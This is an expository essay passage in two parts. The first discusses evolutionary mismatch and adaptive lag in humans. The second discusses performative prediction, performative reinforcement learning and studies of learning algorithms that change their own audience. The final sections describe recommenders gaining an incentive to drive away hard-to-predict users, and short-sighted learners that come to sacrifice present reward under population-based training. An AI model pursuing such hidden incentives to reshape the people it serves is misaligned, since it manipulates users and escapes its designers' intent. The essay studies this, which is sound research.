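The worry that modern environments don't suit human biology is older than the term "mismatch". *Integrating evolutionary, developmental and physiological mismatch* (Griffiths and Bourrat, 2023) traces it to the geneticist Neel, who argued in the 1950s that the fat and salt in modern diets put new selection pressures on human metabolism. Evolutionary psychologists, who study the mind as a product of natural selection, later extended the argument to human psychology. They argue that human ancestors spent most of the last two million years hunting and gathering in small groups in Africa, that selection fitted their minds to that life, and that houses,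 cars, hospitals, guns and computers then arrived too quickly for humans to adapt genetically.

In *Niche Construction, Human Behavior, and the Adaptive-Lag Hypothesis*, Laland and Brown (2006) named this view and tried to refute it. They accept that every species has some adaptive lag, because selection takes time, but dispute only that the lag is unusually large in modern humans.

Yong, Lim and colleagues (2026) defend a version of that claim in *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*. They describe the mind as a collection of if–then rules, such as "if food tastes sweet, eat it now", which worked well when food was scarce and sweetness meant ripe fruit. A new environment can break such a rule in three ways:

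- It can exaggerate the cue. Male jewel beetles try to mate with beer bottles, which are glossier and larger than female beetles.
- It can replace the cue, as when moths steer by street lamps instead of the moon.
- It can leave the cue alone but make the usual response harmful, as when migrating thrushes fly into glass.

Yong and colleagues suggest that humans may be more prone to these failures than other animals because they solve problems with technology. Each solution takes them further from ancestral conditions and creates new problems, which they try to solve with more technology.

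The sweet tooth also shows that a mismatched habit can be very predictable. Food companies can count on people's craving for sugar, which now contributes to heart disease and diabetes.

Claims of this kind depend on knowing what past conditions were like, and that evidence is often missing. Amatori (2025), in *The Evolutionary Misfit*, warns against "paleofantasy", the assumption that ancestral life was uniformly healthier, and points out that human ancestors lived in many habitats. Griffiths and Bourrat consider such claims safest where a condition stayed roughly constant through human evolution and then changed in a documented way. Their example is parasitic gut worms, which have almost disappeared from rich countries.

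### Three reasons to expect a good fit

Laland and Brown's first reason is that people build the world largely to suit themselves. A cup is useful to an animal with nimble hands that can reach its mouth, but useless to most others. Much of what people build also counteracts changes in the environment, as a termite mound does. Clothes, fires and caves reduce the swings in temperature that people feel, so less genetic adaptation is needed.

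Earthworms had aquatic ancestors and still have bodies suited to life in water, because their tunnelling changes the soil in ways that let them draw in plenty of water. An environment can look completely different from the ancestral one and still match it in the ways that matter to the body. A heated flat in Norway looks nothing like the savanna, but on a January night its temperature suits a human body better than the cold outside does.

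Laland and Brown acknowledge a limit to this argument. They claim immediate benefits for those who build things and those who buy them, and they accept that the same activities may harm humanity later. Their claim does not cover people who do neither, such as those who simply live downwind of a factory.

The second reason is that culture can correct the problems it creates. Crowding into towns exposed people to measles, smallpox and typhoid, and many populations eventually responded with drains, sewage plants and water treatment. Genes for short-sightedness did little harm until people took up reading and other close work, and glasses made them mostly harmless again.

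Cultural repair is faster than genetic change but can take longer than a human lifetime. London grew from about 1 million people in 1800 to more than 6.5 million in 1900, with major cholera outbreaks in 1832 and 1854. Longman and Shaw report that illness and death generally increased with industrialisation until the early 20th century. Some people lived their whole lives during what Laland and Brown call a temporary lag. The repair also had a side effect, though one far less harmful than typhoid. Yong and colleagues argue that modern hygiene removes microbes that immune systems need for proper regulation, which contributes to allergies and autoimmune disease.

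The third reason is that populations adapt genetically where they do not adapt culturally. Laland and Brown describe Kwa-speaking yam farmers in West Africa who cleared forest for their crops. Mosquitoes bred in the standing water that collected in the clearings, and malaria became more common. Selection then favoured the sickle-cell gene variant, one copy of which protects against malaria. Other Kwa speakers who farmed differently show no such increase in the variant.

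How fast can this happen? Laland and Brown cite a review of wild populations with a median selection gradient of 0.16, and say that this would shift a trait by one standard deviation in 25 generations, or about 500 years. The standard formula for the change per generation, in standard deviations, is

R = h²β

where β is the selection gradient and h² is heritability, the share of a trait's variation that comes from inherited genetic differences. Their figure implies a heritability of about 0.25, since 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.04 and 25 such steps make 1.

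Genetic change may have helped people adapt to farming, but the same arithmetic shows that it can have done little to adapt them to industrial life. Longman and Shaw count eight or nine generations since the Industrial Revolution began, enough for a shift of at most 0.36 standard deviations, and three since industrial growth accelerated in the mid-20th century, enough for at most 0.12. Even these figures assume that selection pushed steadily in one direction.

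Evolutionary psychologists add that mental mechanisms should change especially slowly because they depend on many genes working together. Laland and Brown reply that the genes involved are almost always unknown, and that small genetic changes can have large effects on complex traits. Their reply answers the claim that minds cannot have changed, but is not evidence that they have.

### Milk before the genes to digest it

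Dairy farming is the standard example of people changing their environment and then evolving in response. Infants produce lactase, an enzyme that breaks down lactose, the sugar in milk. Most people stop producing much of it during childhood, and undigested lactose can then cause cramps, bloating and diarrhoea. Continued production into adulthood, called lactase persistence, occurs in roughly a third of human populations, according to *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*.

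Laland and Brown argue that dairying came before the spread of genes for digesting milk. No gene makes people keep cows, and a comparative study by Holden and Mace found that dairying did spread first. *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe* (2022) added much more direct evidence by combining 6,899 samples of animal fat from ancient pots at 554 sites with DNA from more than 1,700 prehistoric people. It showed that milk use was widespread in Europe from the start of farming, when almost no adults could digest lactose.

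The gap may be longer than that study suggests. In *Palaeoproteomic and genetic insights into millennial-scale dairy consumption in Armenia*, Antonosyan, Hovhannisyan and colleagues (2026) rechecked the DNA of a person from Ukraine, dated to around 4000 BC, who had been reported as an early carrier of the main European variant for lactase persistence. They found only one DNA fragment with the variant and could not rule out an error.

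| Date | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 9th millennium BC | Ages at which herders in south-west Asia slaughtered sheep and goats suggest dairying |
| 7th millennium BC | Oldest known milk fat in pots, in north-west Anatolia |
| 4700–4600 BC | Earliest carrier of the variant in the 2022 study |
| 3000–2000 BC | Oldest carrier that Antonosyan and colleagues confirmed among the samples they checked |
| About 2000 BC | Variant first reaches appreciable frequency |

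*The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians*, however, reports that selection near the lactase gene began thousands of years before the persistence variant appeared, so milk cannot explain all the selection in that stretch of DNA.

The 2022 study also undermined the usual explanation, that people who could digest milk simply got more food from it. If that were the reason, selection should have been strongest where people used the most milk, but a model based on this idea explained the ancient DNA no better than one with constant selection everywhere. The DNA data were 284 times more probable under a model in which selection followed settlement density than under constant selection, and 689 times more probable under one in which it followed rises and falls in population.

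The researchers propose that milk usually caused only discomfort in people who lacked lactase, but that the diarrhoea it gave them could kill someone who was already starving or had an infection. Farming contributed to both dangers through crop failures, crowded settlements and life close to animals. On this account, the human gut was mismatched to the whole farming way of life, not just to milk. The evidence is indirect because it uses settlement density as a proxy for exposure to disease. A model based on sunlight also fit the data better than one that assumed constant selection, which is consistent with an older theory that milk made up for a lack of vitamin D.

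The lag hardly matters in modern Britain. Among about 333,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large health study, 92% of those without lactase persistence mainly used cow's milk, compared with 93% of those with it. The variant had no meaningful effect on how many children people had. Drinking milk without lactase persistence can be dangerous in a famine but harmless where food and clean water are plentiful.

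Armenians may have adapted to milk through culture rather than genes. Antonosyan and colleagues estimate that the European variant has a frequency of only 6–8% there today, although people in the South Caucasus have used milk since at least the fourth millennium BC. Much of Armenia's dairy food is fermented, including a yoghurt called *matsun*, and *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans* explains that making yoghurt or cheese reduces the lactose. Antonosyan and colleagues offer fermentation as a speculative explanation for the variant's rarity, and they can't exclude an unidentified persistence variant.

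Laland and Brown cite milk to show that genetic evolution catches up with cultural change, while Amatori cites it to show that this happens slowly and only in some places. The dates support both points. Europeans did adapt genetically, but this took thousands of years and involved a single simple trait.

### Ten thousand years of selection

Laland and Brown had only a handful of genetic examples in 2006. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people and looked for variants that became steadily more or less common, beyond what migration and chance could explain. They found strong evidence of selection at 479 separate places in the genome, compared with 21 in a 2024 study. Selection on traits related to immunity and metabolism was stronger in the Bronze Age than before farming. New diets,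 larger populations and closer contact with animals, all brought about by people, could explain this.

The average genetic score for body fat, based on variants that predict higher body fat today, fell by about one standard deviation in ten thousand years. This fits the idea that genes for storing fat helped hunter-gatherers survive lean periods but became harmful once people produced their own food. However, Akbari and colleagues estimated the variants' effects from people in industrial societies, so the scores may not reliably predict body fat in ancient people.

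The speed of the change gives Laland and Brown less support. Akbari and colleagues use 29 years per generation, which makes ten thousand years about 345 generations. The body-fat score therefore changed about 13 times more slowly than Laland and Brown's estimate of one standard deviation in 25 generations, even though it was one of the clearer signals in the study.

Adapting to one danger can also create another. Over the last four thousand years, a genetic variant that greatly raises the risk of coeliac disease, a harmful reaction to the gluten in wheat, went from almost absent to a frequency of about 20%. Akbari and colleagues suspect that it protected against infection. Farming had reached most of Europe before the variant spread, so selection left some people less suited to a food that was already a staple.

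Genetic adaptation is also a grim way for a population to become suited to its environment again, because genes spread when people without them die earlier or have fewer children. Strong selection in the Bronze Age is evidence that populations were adapting, and also that many people were badly suited to the conditions around them.

### Measured harm from food and light

Diet is the mismatch that both sides accept. Laland and Brown concede that people crave salt, fat and sugar because these were once scarce, and that people now eat enough of them to become ill. They call such cases exceptions and suggest that pills or genetic engineering may eventually fix the problem.

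Some dietary mismatch arises within a single lifetime, without genetic change. Amatori describes people whose mothers were pregnant during the Dutch Hunger Winter, a wartime famine. Their metabolism changed in lasting ways, and those who later lived with plenty of food had a higher risk of obesity, diabetes and heart disease. One explanation is that their bodies had prepared before birth for scarcity, but food became plentiful within a few decades.

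Artificial light at night is another self-made condition. Longman and Shaw cite a randomised crossover trial in which sleeping with a light on raised a blood marker of inflammation. The design is strong because each participant experienced both conditions and could be compared with themselves. But the trial measured a marker, not disease, so it cannot show how much illness sleeping with a light on causes.

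Evidence on industrial surroundings as a whole is more mixed. A study of 345,143 Dutch residents found more infections of the gut, airways and urinary tract in neighbourhoods with less greenery. A Chinese study found less dysentery in greener areas but more tuberculosis and malaria. In experiments, people did worse on tests of attention and memory after walking for about an hour in a city than in a forest. Longman and Shaw acknowledge that good, reproducible studies are scarce and call for experiments that last days instead of minutes.

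### Harm to health and harm to reproduction

The two camps often talk past each other because they measure different things. Griffiths and Bourrat's general definition of mismatch makes this easy to see. A trait P is mismatched if

f(P, E_m) < f(P, E_r)

where E_m is the actual environment, E_r is a reference environment, and f is whatever measure of success the researcher chooses. Biologists usually choose fitness, which depends on surviving and having children. Doctors are more interested in health.

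A person who has four children, develops diabetes at 60 and dies of a heart attack at 70 has reproduced successfully despite poor health later in life. Amatori explains that selection acts weakly on harm that comes after reproduction, and that a gene can spread because it helps the young even though it damages the old. Chronic disease is also more common partly because more people live long enough to get it, so mismatch doesn't account for the whole rise.

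Laland and Brown chose fitness as their measure, and their main evidence is population growth. Human numbers soared after people took up farming, which would be strange if the change had made them badly adapted. This is good evidence that farming, technology and medicine together raised survival and reproduction, but weak evidence about any particular habit, because vaccines can save more people than eating too much sugar kills. A population can also grow while many of its members are in poor health. Akbari and colleagues note that the skeletons of early European farmers show signs of poor nutrition, although farming populations were growing.

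The argument also looks weaker than it did in 2006. Laland and Brown wrote that human numbers should dwindle if modern behaviour were largely maladaptive, and that nobody expected this in the foreseeable future. Two-thirds of people now live in countries where women have too few children to replace the population. Longman and Shaw attribute part of the decline in births to pollution. They cite a 51.6% fall in average sperm concentration between 1973 and 2018, and a meta-analysis linking air pollution to lower sperm counts. But they also list later childbearing, women's education and careers, changing norms and better contraception as causes. They do not show how much each cause contributes.

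So a person can do well on either measure and badly on the other. A couple who choose to have one child and live in good health to 90 have low fitness, but few doctors would call them badly adapted. Determining whether humans are *unusually* mismatched would require comparing them with other species on the same measure, and that comparison is missing. Laland and Brown suspect that humans have less adaptive lag than other primates, while Yong and colleagues suspect that humans are more prone to mismatch than other animals. Both claims remain conjectures, and the meta-analysis of constructed environments can't settle the matter because it drew on wild populations.

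### Which conditions people control well

People are good at controlling room temperature. A cold person notices within minutes, knows the cause, and benefits at once from lighting a fire. People do much worse with conditions whose harm is slow, spread over many people, or hard to trace. Longman and Shaw cite research in which fine particles in the air made chess players more likely to choose bad moves. A player who loses a game that way has no reason to blame the air and couldn't clean it alone.

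Sugar is a slightly different case because the feedback is quick but misleading. A biscuit gives pleasure within seconds, while the damage takes decades. A habit that depends on immediate reward will therefore lead people to keep eating too much sugar, even if they know the danger.

This pattern is an inference from a few examples, not an established finding. Laland and Brown come closest to describing it, writing that culture may fail to respond because a remedy costs too much or because people don't realise what they are doing to their environment. Yong and colleagues add that people who feel insecure tend to put their own survival ahead of collective solutions. Neither paper tests whether the speed or visibility of feedback predicts which problems people solve.

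Sanitation doesn't fit the pattern neatly. The microbes were invisible and no household could build a sewer system alone, yet many cities solved the problem. But cholera killed quickly and in public, which may have made the danger harder to ignore than a gradual rise in diabetes. A proper test would rank many self-made problems by how quickly and clearly they hurt the people who cause them, and check whether that ranking predicts how long each problem lasted.

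## Predictive models that change the outcomes they predict

A bank that forecasts which borrowers will default also influences whether they do. A high risk score leads the bank to charge a high interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues used this example to introduce their theory in "Performative Prediction" (2020). Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that the bank might solve this part of the problem by forecasting default separately for each interest rate. Applicants who find out what the model rewards and change their finances to match are harder to deal with.

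Some school districts in the United States predict which students are unlikely to graduate, then give those students extra help so that the predictions turn out wrong. A new model trained on the results may rate similar students as likely to graduate, because the data include the effect of the help.

### A distribution that depends on the model

Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed source of data in standard machine learning with a distribution map, written D(θ). Here θ stands for a model's parameters, and D(θ) is the distribution of inputs and outcomes that appears once that model is in use. They call a model's average loss on the data it produces its performative risk:

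PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

The loss ℓ measures how badly the model does on one case. The parameters appear twice, because changing the model changes both the forecasts and the cases on which they are scored. This leads to two different ideas of a good model:

- A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data its own use produces. Retraining on those data returns the same model.
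- A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all, when each candidate is scored on the data it would itself produce.

A developer can check stability by collecting current data, retraining and seeing whether the model changes. Checking optimality is much harder because it depends on how people would respond to models that nobody has used. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data never contradict a stable model, even if a better one exists.

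The theory also needs a measure of influence. A distribution map is ε-sensitive if, for any two models θ and θ′,

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

The right-hand side is ε times the distance between the two sets of parameters. W is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other if both were heaps of soil. When ε is zero, the model has no influence on the data, and when ε is large, a small change to the model can change the data a lot.

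### A coin whose bias depends on the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues give an example simple enough to solve by hand. They describe it as a biased coin, but it also works as a toy version of the bank. Each applicant has a feature x, which is +1 or −1, and an outcome y, which is 1 for default and 0 for repayment. The model forecasts a default probability of ½ + θx, while the true probability is ½ + μx + εθx. The number μ is how much the feature matters by itself, and ε is how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. The expected squared loss is

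0.25 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

Suppose μ is 0.2 and the bank trained its model before the forecasts had any effect, so θ is also 0.2. The model gives applicants with x = +1 a 70% chance of default and the others a 30% chance. The table shows what happens if the bank keeps this model. We calculated the numbers ourselves, and we added the negative value of ε to the example to cover forecasts that move outcomes away from what they predict.

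| ε | True default rate when x = +1 | Loss of the old model | Lowest loss any model could have on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 0.19 | 0.1875 |
| −0.25 | 65% | 0.23 | 0.2275 |

When ε is 0.25, the old model is out of date because it still uses a slope of 0.2, while the true slope is now 0.25. Its loss nevertheless falls from 0.21 to 0.19, because the forecasts have pushed the default rates of the two groups of applicants further apart, so the feature predicts default better. When ε is −0.25, the two default rates move closer to 50%, which makes outcomes harder to predict, and the loss rises to 0.23.

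Being out of date worsens the model's performance by 0.0025 in both cases. The rest of the change comes from the world becoming easier or harder to predict. An agent's influence can therefore make its rule stale and its surroundings more predictable at the same time, and the sign of the feedback determines whether its performance gets better or worse. Whether the old model counts as mismatched depends on the baseline. It performs slightly worse than the best available model in both cases, but worse than it did before only when the feedback is negative.

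If the bank retrains, the best fit to the latest data is

θ(next) = μ + εθ

With ε at 0.25, θ goes from 0.2 to 0.25, then 0.2625, and approaches the stable value μ/(1 − ε), about 0.267. At that value, the bank forecasts that 76.7% of the riskier group will default, and 76.7% do. The loss is about 0.179.

The optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.4. At that value the bank forecasts a 90% default rate for the riskier group, but only 80% default. The forecasts are too extreme, yet the loss is 0.17, lower than the stable model's, because they push the two groups' default rates further apart. A bank using the stable model would reject the optimal one if it tested it on existing data, where the optimal model's loss would be about 0.197. The optimal model does better only after borrowers respond to its forecasts, so its advantage comes from steering them.

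The feedback raises the riskier applicants' default rate from 70% to 76.7% under the stable model and to 80% under the optimal one. The optimal model is optimal only in the accuracy of its forecasts.

Negative feedback does not always make outcomes less predictable. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, describe forecasts of travel time on one route. A forecast of a slow trip keeps drivers away, which makes the trip faster. To use invented numbers in their formula, suppose the trip takes 30 minutes in sunshine, rain adds 12 minutes, and each forecast minute above 30 takes half a minute off the real time. On a rainy day, a forecast of 42 minutes keeps enough drivers away to bring the trip down to 36, while a forecast of 38 minutes comes exactly true. The 38-minute forecast is both stable and optimal, and it reduces the delay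 from rain to 8 minutes. The coin example differs because chance decides each outcome, and negative feedback weakens the only clue the model has.

### When retraining settles down

Retraining in its simplest form means fitting a new model to the data that the current one produced, putting the new one into use, and repeating. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this leads to a single stable model under three conditions:

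- The loss is strongly convex. As the parameters vary, it curves upwards at least as sharply as a bowl with curvature γ.
- The loss is smooth. Its slope changes by at most β times any change in the parameters or the data.
- The influence is weak enough, with ε < γ/β.

After k rounds, the distance to the stable model is at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ times the initial distance. If εβ/γ is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold. If any one of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found the same limit, γ/β, for gradient descent, which moves the parameters a small step at each update instead of refitting the model completely. In their experiments, collecting more data between releases worked better when influence was strong, and releasing every update worked better when it was weak.

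Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining in a simulation of credit scoring. They used 18,357 records from a public data set, with ten features per person; about 45% of the records were defaults. Simulated applicants changed three features to lower their predicted risk: the share of their available credit they used, their number of open credit lines, and their number of real-estate loans. A larger ε made these features easier to change. Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large.

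The theorem's condition was stricter than necessary in this case. The researchers set γ to 1,000 divided by the number of records, about 0.054, and β was at least 2, so the theorem guaranteed convergence only for ε below about 0.027. Of the values they tried, only 0.01 was that small. None of the values met the paper's limit for gradient descent, but that method still converged for the small ones.

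The simulation used real records, but a formula produced the applicants' responses, and changing a feature never affected whether someone defaulted. It therefore tested the shoe-buying kind of feedback but not the interest-rate kind.

A stable model can also perform badly. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, if the loss changes only gradually with the data, every stable model is close to every optimal one, but the bound on that distance grows with ε. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk of any available model. This happens whenever ε is above γ/(2β), so when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, retraining converges to this worst model.

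The same thing can happen in a bookshop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shop gives a share θ of its display table to poetry. Customers buy what they see, so demand z is 0.75θ, and the profit from poetry is θz − θ²/2. If demand were fixed, the most profitable share would be θ = z. The manager starts by giving poetry the whole table, observes demand of 0.75 and earns 0.25. If demand stayed the same, cutting the share to 0.75 would raise profit to 0.28. But demand falls to 0.56 and profit to 0.14, so the manager cuts the share again. Eventually there is no poetry on the table and no demand for it. The sales data now support the manager's decision, although a table full of poetry would have earned more.

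### Forecasts that cause a sudden change

The convergence theorem assumes that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. Much earlier work relies on a similar assumption. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, asked whether a published forecast could come true even though people react to it. Their answer, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell it, is that some forecast always can if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. If both are numbers from 0 to 1, a forecast of 0 cannot be too high and a forecast of 1 cannot be too low, so some forecast in that range must be exactly right.

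This argument fails when outcomes jump suddenly as predictions change, which is common because people often act on thresholds. A doctor may treat only patients whose predicted risk is above a fixed level. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from Wisconsin, where schools help students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, and the actual graduation rate jumps at that cutoff.

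Perdomo and colleagues constructed an extreme case, which a free concert can illustrate. Everyone stays at home if the organisers forecast at least a 50% chance of overcrowding, and everyone comes if they forecast less, so no forecast is stable. If the organisers base each forecast on the latest concert alone, they alternate between 0% and 100% and are wrong every time, with a squared loss of 1. Always forecasting 50% would cut the loss to 0.25.

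The organisers do much better if they use the average of all the concerts so far. Starting from 0, their forecasts go 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, getting closer to one half. Farina and Perdomo showed that this is one instance of a general result about no-regret learners. A learner has no regret if, over many rounds, its average loss is almost as low as that of the best single model chosen in hindsight, even against an opponent who picks the data after seeing each model. People who react to forecasts are, at worst, such an opponent, so the learner's past models form a stable mixture, whatever the distribution map. A developer uses a mixture by picking one of its models at random each time. The mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces.

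Randomness makes this possible. When εβ/γ is above 1, finding a single stable model can be PPAD-hard, so an efficient method for it would also solve a large family of problems with no known efficient solution. With sudden jumps, a single stable model may not exist.

Trying many models takes a long time, though. A large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reduced the number of releases to roughly d·log(1/gap), where d is the number of parameters and the gap is how far the mixture may be from perfect stability. It also proved that no method can do much better in the worst case when the gap is small. For ten parameters and a gap of 0.01, this is about 46 releases, ignoring constants, compared with about 10,000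 for ordinary gradient descent. When εβ/γ is at most 1, the developer can replace the mixture with a single stable model by averaging the parameters.

These results still require a convex loss. Farina and Perdomo found a case with a non-convex loss in which every mixture is at least 0.25 away from stability. Deep neural networks generally have non-convex losses, so the theorems do not cover them.

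The results for no-regret learners also extend to several forecasters who share an environment, such as competing navigation apps, and to people whose behaviour depends on every model they have encountered, such as listeners whose taste reflects years of recommended playlists. The guarantee is limited, however, because it compares the learner with other models only on the data that actually appeared, not on the data those models would have produced. A music service could narrow its listeners' taste for ten years and still satisfy the guarantee, as long as its forecasts fitted the narrowed taste.

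### Strong influence and a steady signal

Strong feedback need not drown out everything else. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers a video service that predicts how long people will watch each video. The watch time depends partly on the video's quality, which the service does not affect, and partly on the prediction, because the service displays promising videos more prominently. If f(t) is the prediction at round t, simple retraining gives

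f(t+1) = a·quality + b·f(t)

where a and b are the strengths of the two effects. If b is 0.9 and a is 0.1, each round leaves 90% of the previous error, so about a tenth remains after 22 rounds. The predictions then rank the videos by quality, although the service's own influence on viewing is nine times stronger.

If b is 1 or more, this simple form of retraining no longer converges. Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions can make it converge. A penalty of size δ divides the right-hand side of the formula by 1 + δ, so retraining converges if 1 + δ is greater than b. The predicted watch times are then generally too low or too high, but the ranking is still correct.

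This depends on the service influencing all videos equally. Hardt also analyses influence that varies between videos, in which case the predictions can be misleading. If two videos of equal quality each add 0.1 to the watch time, but b is 0.9 for one and 0.5 for the other, their predictions settle at 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 and 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2. The first video appears five times better only because it is easier for the service to promote, and retraining will never correct this.

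The same mathematics applies to language models trained on text written by earlier models. Suppose a share λ of each new training set comes from the latest model and the rest is real text from a fixed source. With unlimited data and perfect training, the difference between the model's word probabilities and the real ones is multiplied by λ each round. Even if 90% of the text is synthetic, about a tenth of the original error remains after 22 rounds. If all of it is synthetic, the model does not change.

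Developers more often keep all their old data and add to it, which makes the correction much slower. Hardt shows that the error after t rounds is roughly proportional to t^(−r), where r is the fraction of newly added text that is real. Halving the error takes four times as many rounds if r is one half, and about a thousand times as many if r is one tenth.

A model that trains only on its own output does worse in practice than in this idealised analysis. Hardt cites several studies in which models repeatedly trained on generated data lost part of the original distribution or otherwise degraded, which some researchers call model collapse. Sampling explains part of this. A phrase that appears in one in 10,000 of a model's sentences has about a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 10,000 sentences. If the next model gives the phrase a probability of zero, later models can't recover it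 unless real text is added to their training data. The output becomes less varied, and in that sense easier to predict, but it fits human writing less well.

### Agents that change how their world works

The models discussed so far only make forecasts, which other people act on. In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses actions itself and learns a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, from the rewards it receives. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, extended the theory to policies that change the agent's environment. The policy in use can affect both the rewards and the probabilities of moving from one situation to another. A policy is performatively stable if it is the best one for the environment it creates. Mandal and colleagues proved that repeated retraining, with an added penalty term, reaches such a policy if the environment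 does not respond too strongly. They then used a simulated grid world to study how convergence depends on the settings.

Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) lets the environment depend on its own previous state as well as the current policy, as when a chatbot's users adapt slowly to a new version. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises earlier work for pursuing stable but suboptimal policies, and seeks a method for finding the optimal one.

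Randomising between policies helps less in reinforcement learning than it does in forecasting. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of stability. A mixture of policies is locally stable if the agent cannot improve its choices when each situation is weighted by how often the current policy reaches it. The mixture is globally stable if no other policy would do better in the environments that the current policies create, including in situations that they rarely reach. Mandal proves that a learning algorithm can always achieve local stability, even if the environment responds abruptly. But in one example, where a chain of steps leads to either a rewarding or a worthless final state, every mixture of policies falls short of global stability by a fixed amount, even though a locally stable solution exists.

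An agent can therefore look well adapted because its own behaviour keeps it out of situations it would handle badly. Similarly, the bookshop collects no data on how a full table of poetry would sell.

Influence over transitions causes this difficulty. Mandal's guarantee of global stability holds however rewards respond to the policy, but the remaining gap grows with how much the transitions can vary. The guarantee is also weak for agents that plan far ahead. Suppose an agent values each reward at 90% of what it would be worth one step earlier. If each reward is at most 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10. Ignoring constants, the guarantee bounds the gap at 900 times the range over which transitions vary, so it is useful only if that range is below about 0.01. The true gap may be much smaller, but Mandal also proves that no algorithm can remove it in every case if the agent learns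 only from its own experience.

### Measuring influence on real people

All these results depend on how strongly a model affects its surroundings, but few of the papers measure this outside a simulation. *Performative Power* (2022) proposes a measure for online platforms, which is roughly the largest average change in people's behaviour that a platform could cause by changing its algorithm. This is close to influence as defined here. It differs from ε, which measures the response to a given change in the model, not how large a change the platform could make.

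The paper applies the measure to a study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam, who estimated that moving an advertisement from the second position to the first added 0.0048 clicks each time it appeared. The average click rate in the second position was about 0.0233, so the move raised clicks by 21%.

This is a minimum estimate of the platform's power, because the platform can do more than swap two positions. The estimate comes from observational data, so it depends on how well Narayanan and Kalyanam separated the effect of position from the tendency of more appealing advertisements to appear first. It covers an immediate response to one page and doesn't show whether people's later searches or interests changed.

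## A recommender that changes its own audience

A news recommender can get better at predicting clicks by learning about its readers or by changing them. For example, the site may come to attract mainly people whose clicks are easy to predict. Krueger and colleagues studied when learning algorithms change their audience this way even though their designers wanted only better predictions. In an earlier version of their paper, they called such changes "self-induced distributional shift".

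They distinguish incentives that are present, revealed and pursued:

- An incentive is present if the behaviour would improve the algorithm's score.
- It is revealed if the algorithm, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than by chance. Otherwise it is hidden.
- The algorithm pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

Suppose teenagers click on almost anything, while pensioners nearly always click on gardening. Driving the teenagers away would make clicks easier to predict, so the recommender has an incentive to do it. An algorithm that learns only whether each prediction was right can't detect this incentive, because nothing in its training links today's recommendations to tomorrow's visitors. Even an algorithm that could learn this link might not act on the incentive, since it may be hard to work out which articles put teenagers off.

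Developers often hide incentives from a model on purpose. For example, a model would score better if it memorised the answers to its final test, so developers keep the test out of its training data. Krueger and colleagues were more concerned about incentives that stay hidden by accident, because a new training method could reveal them to the model even if the developers never changed how it was scored.

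### Two tests of short-sightedness

Changing the audience raises a recommender's score only later, so a learner that optimizes only its present score should have no incentive to do it. Krueger and colleagues built two very simple tests of whether supposedly short-sighted learners behave that way.

In the supervised test, the learner predicts two numbers each round. Both average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each in the current round. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. With squared error as the score, a prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected error on the second number. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, doing this every round cuts the total expected error from 2 to about 1.25. A learner fails the test if it makes these worse predictions to reduce its later error.

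The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Its reward depends on what it did last round and what it does now:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by half a point and lowers the next round's reward by a full point. An agent that always defects therefore earns −1/2 per round, while one that always cooperates earns 0. Cooperation still counts as failure here because the designers told the agent to maximise only its present reward, and an agent that cooperates is giving up some of that reward for a better situation later.

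Ordinary short-sighted learners almost always passed. In the game, Krueger and colleagues trained the agent with REINFORCE, which makes an action more likely when a good reward follows it, counting only the reward from the same round. Defecting earns more in that round whatever the agent did before, so the agent learned to defect. In the supervised test, each round's error pulled the second prediction back towards zero, and the benefit of a nonzero prediction arrived too late to affect that adjustment.

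### Why copying the best performers changes the result

The learners often failed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, the loop replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner was as short-sighted as before, and the outer loop judged it only on its last round.

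Cooperation can survive this, as a small example shows. Suppose five agents are all cooperating and earning 0, and the outer loop compares their rewards after every round. One agent switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so the outer loop replaces another agent with a copy of it. But each defector earns 1/2 for only one round. After that, its own previous defection lowers its reward to −1/2, which is less than the cooperators earn, so the outer loop starts replacing defectors with copies of cooperators. Although the outer loop compares rewards from a single round, those rewards depend on how each agent behaved earlier.

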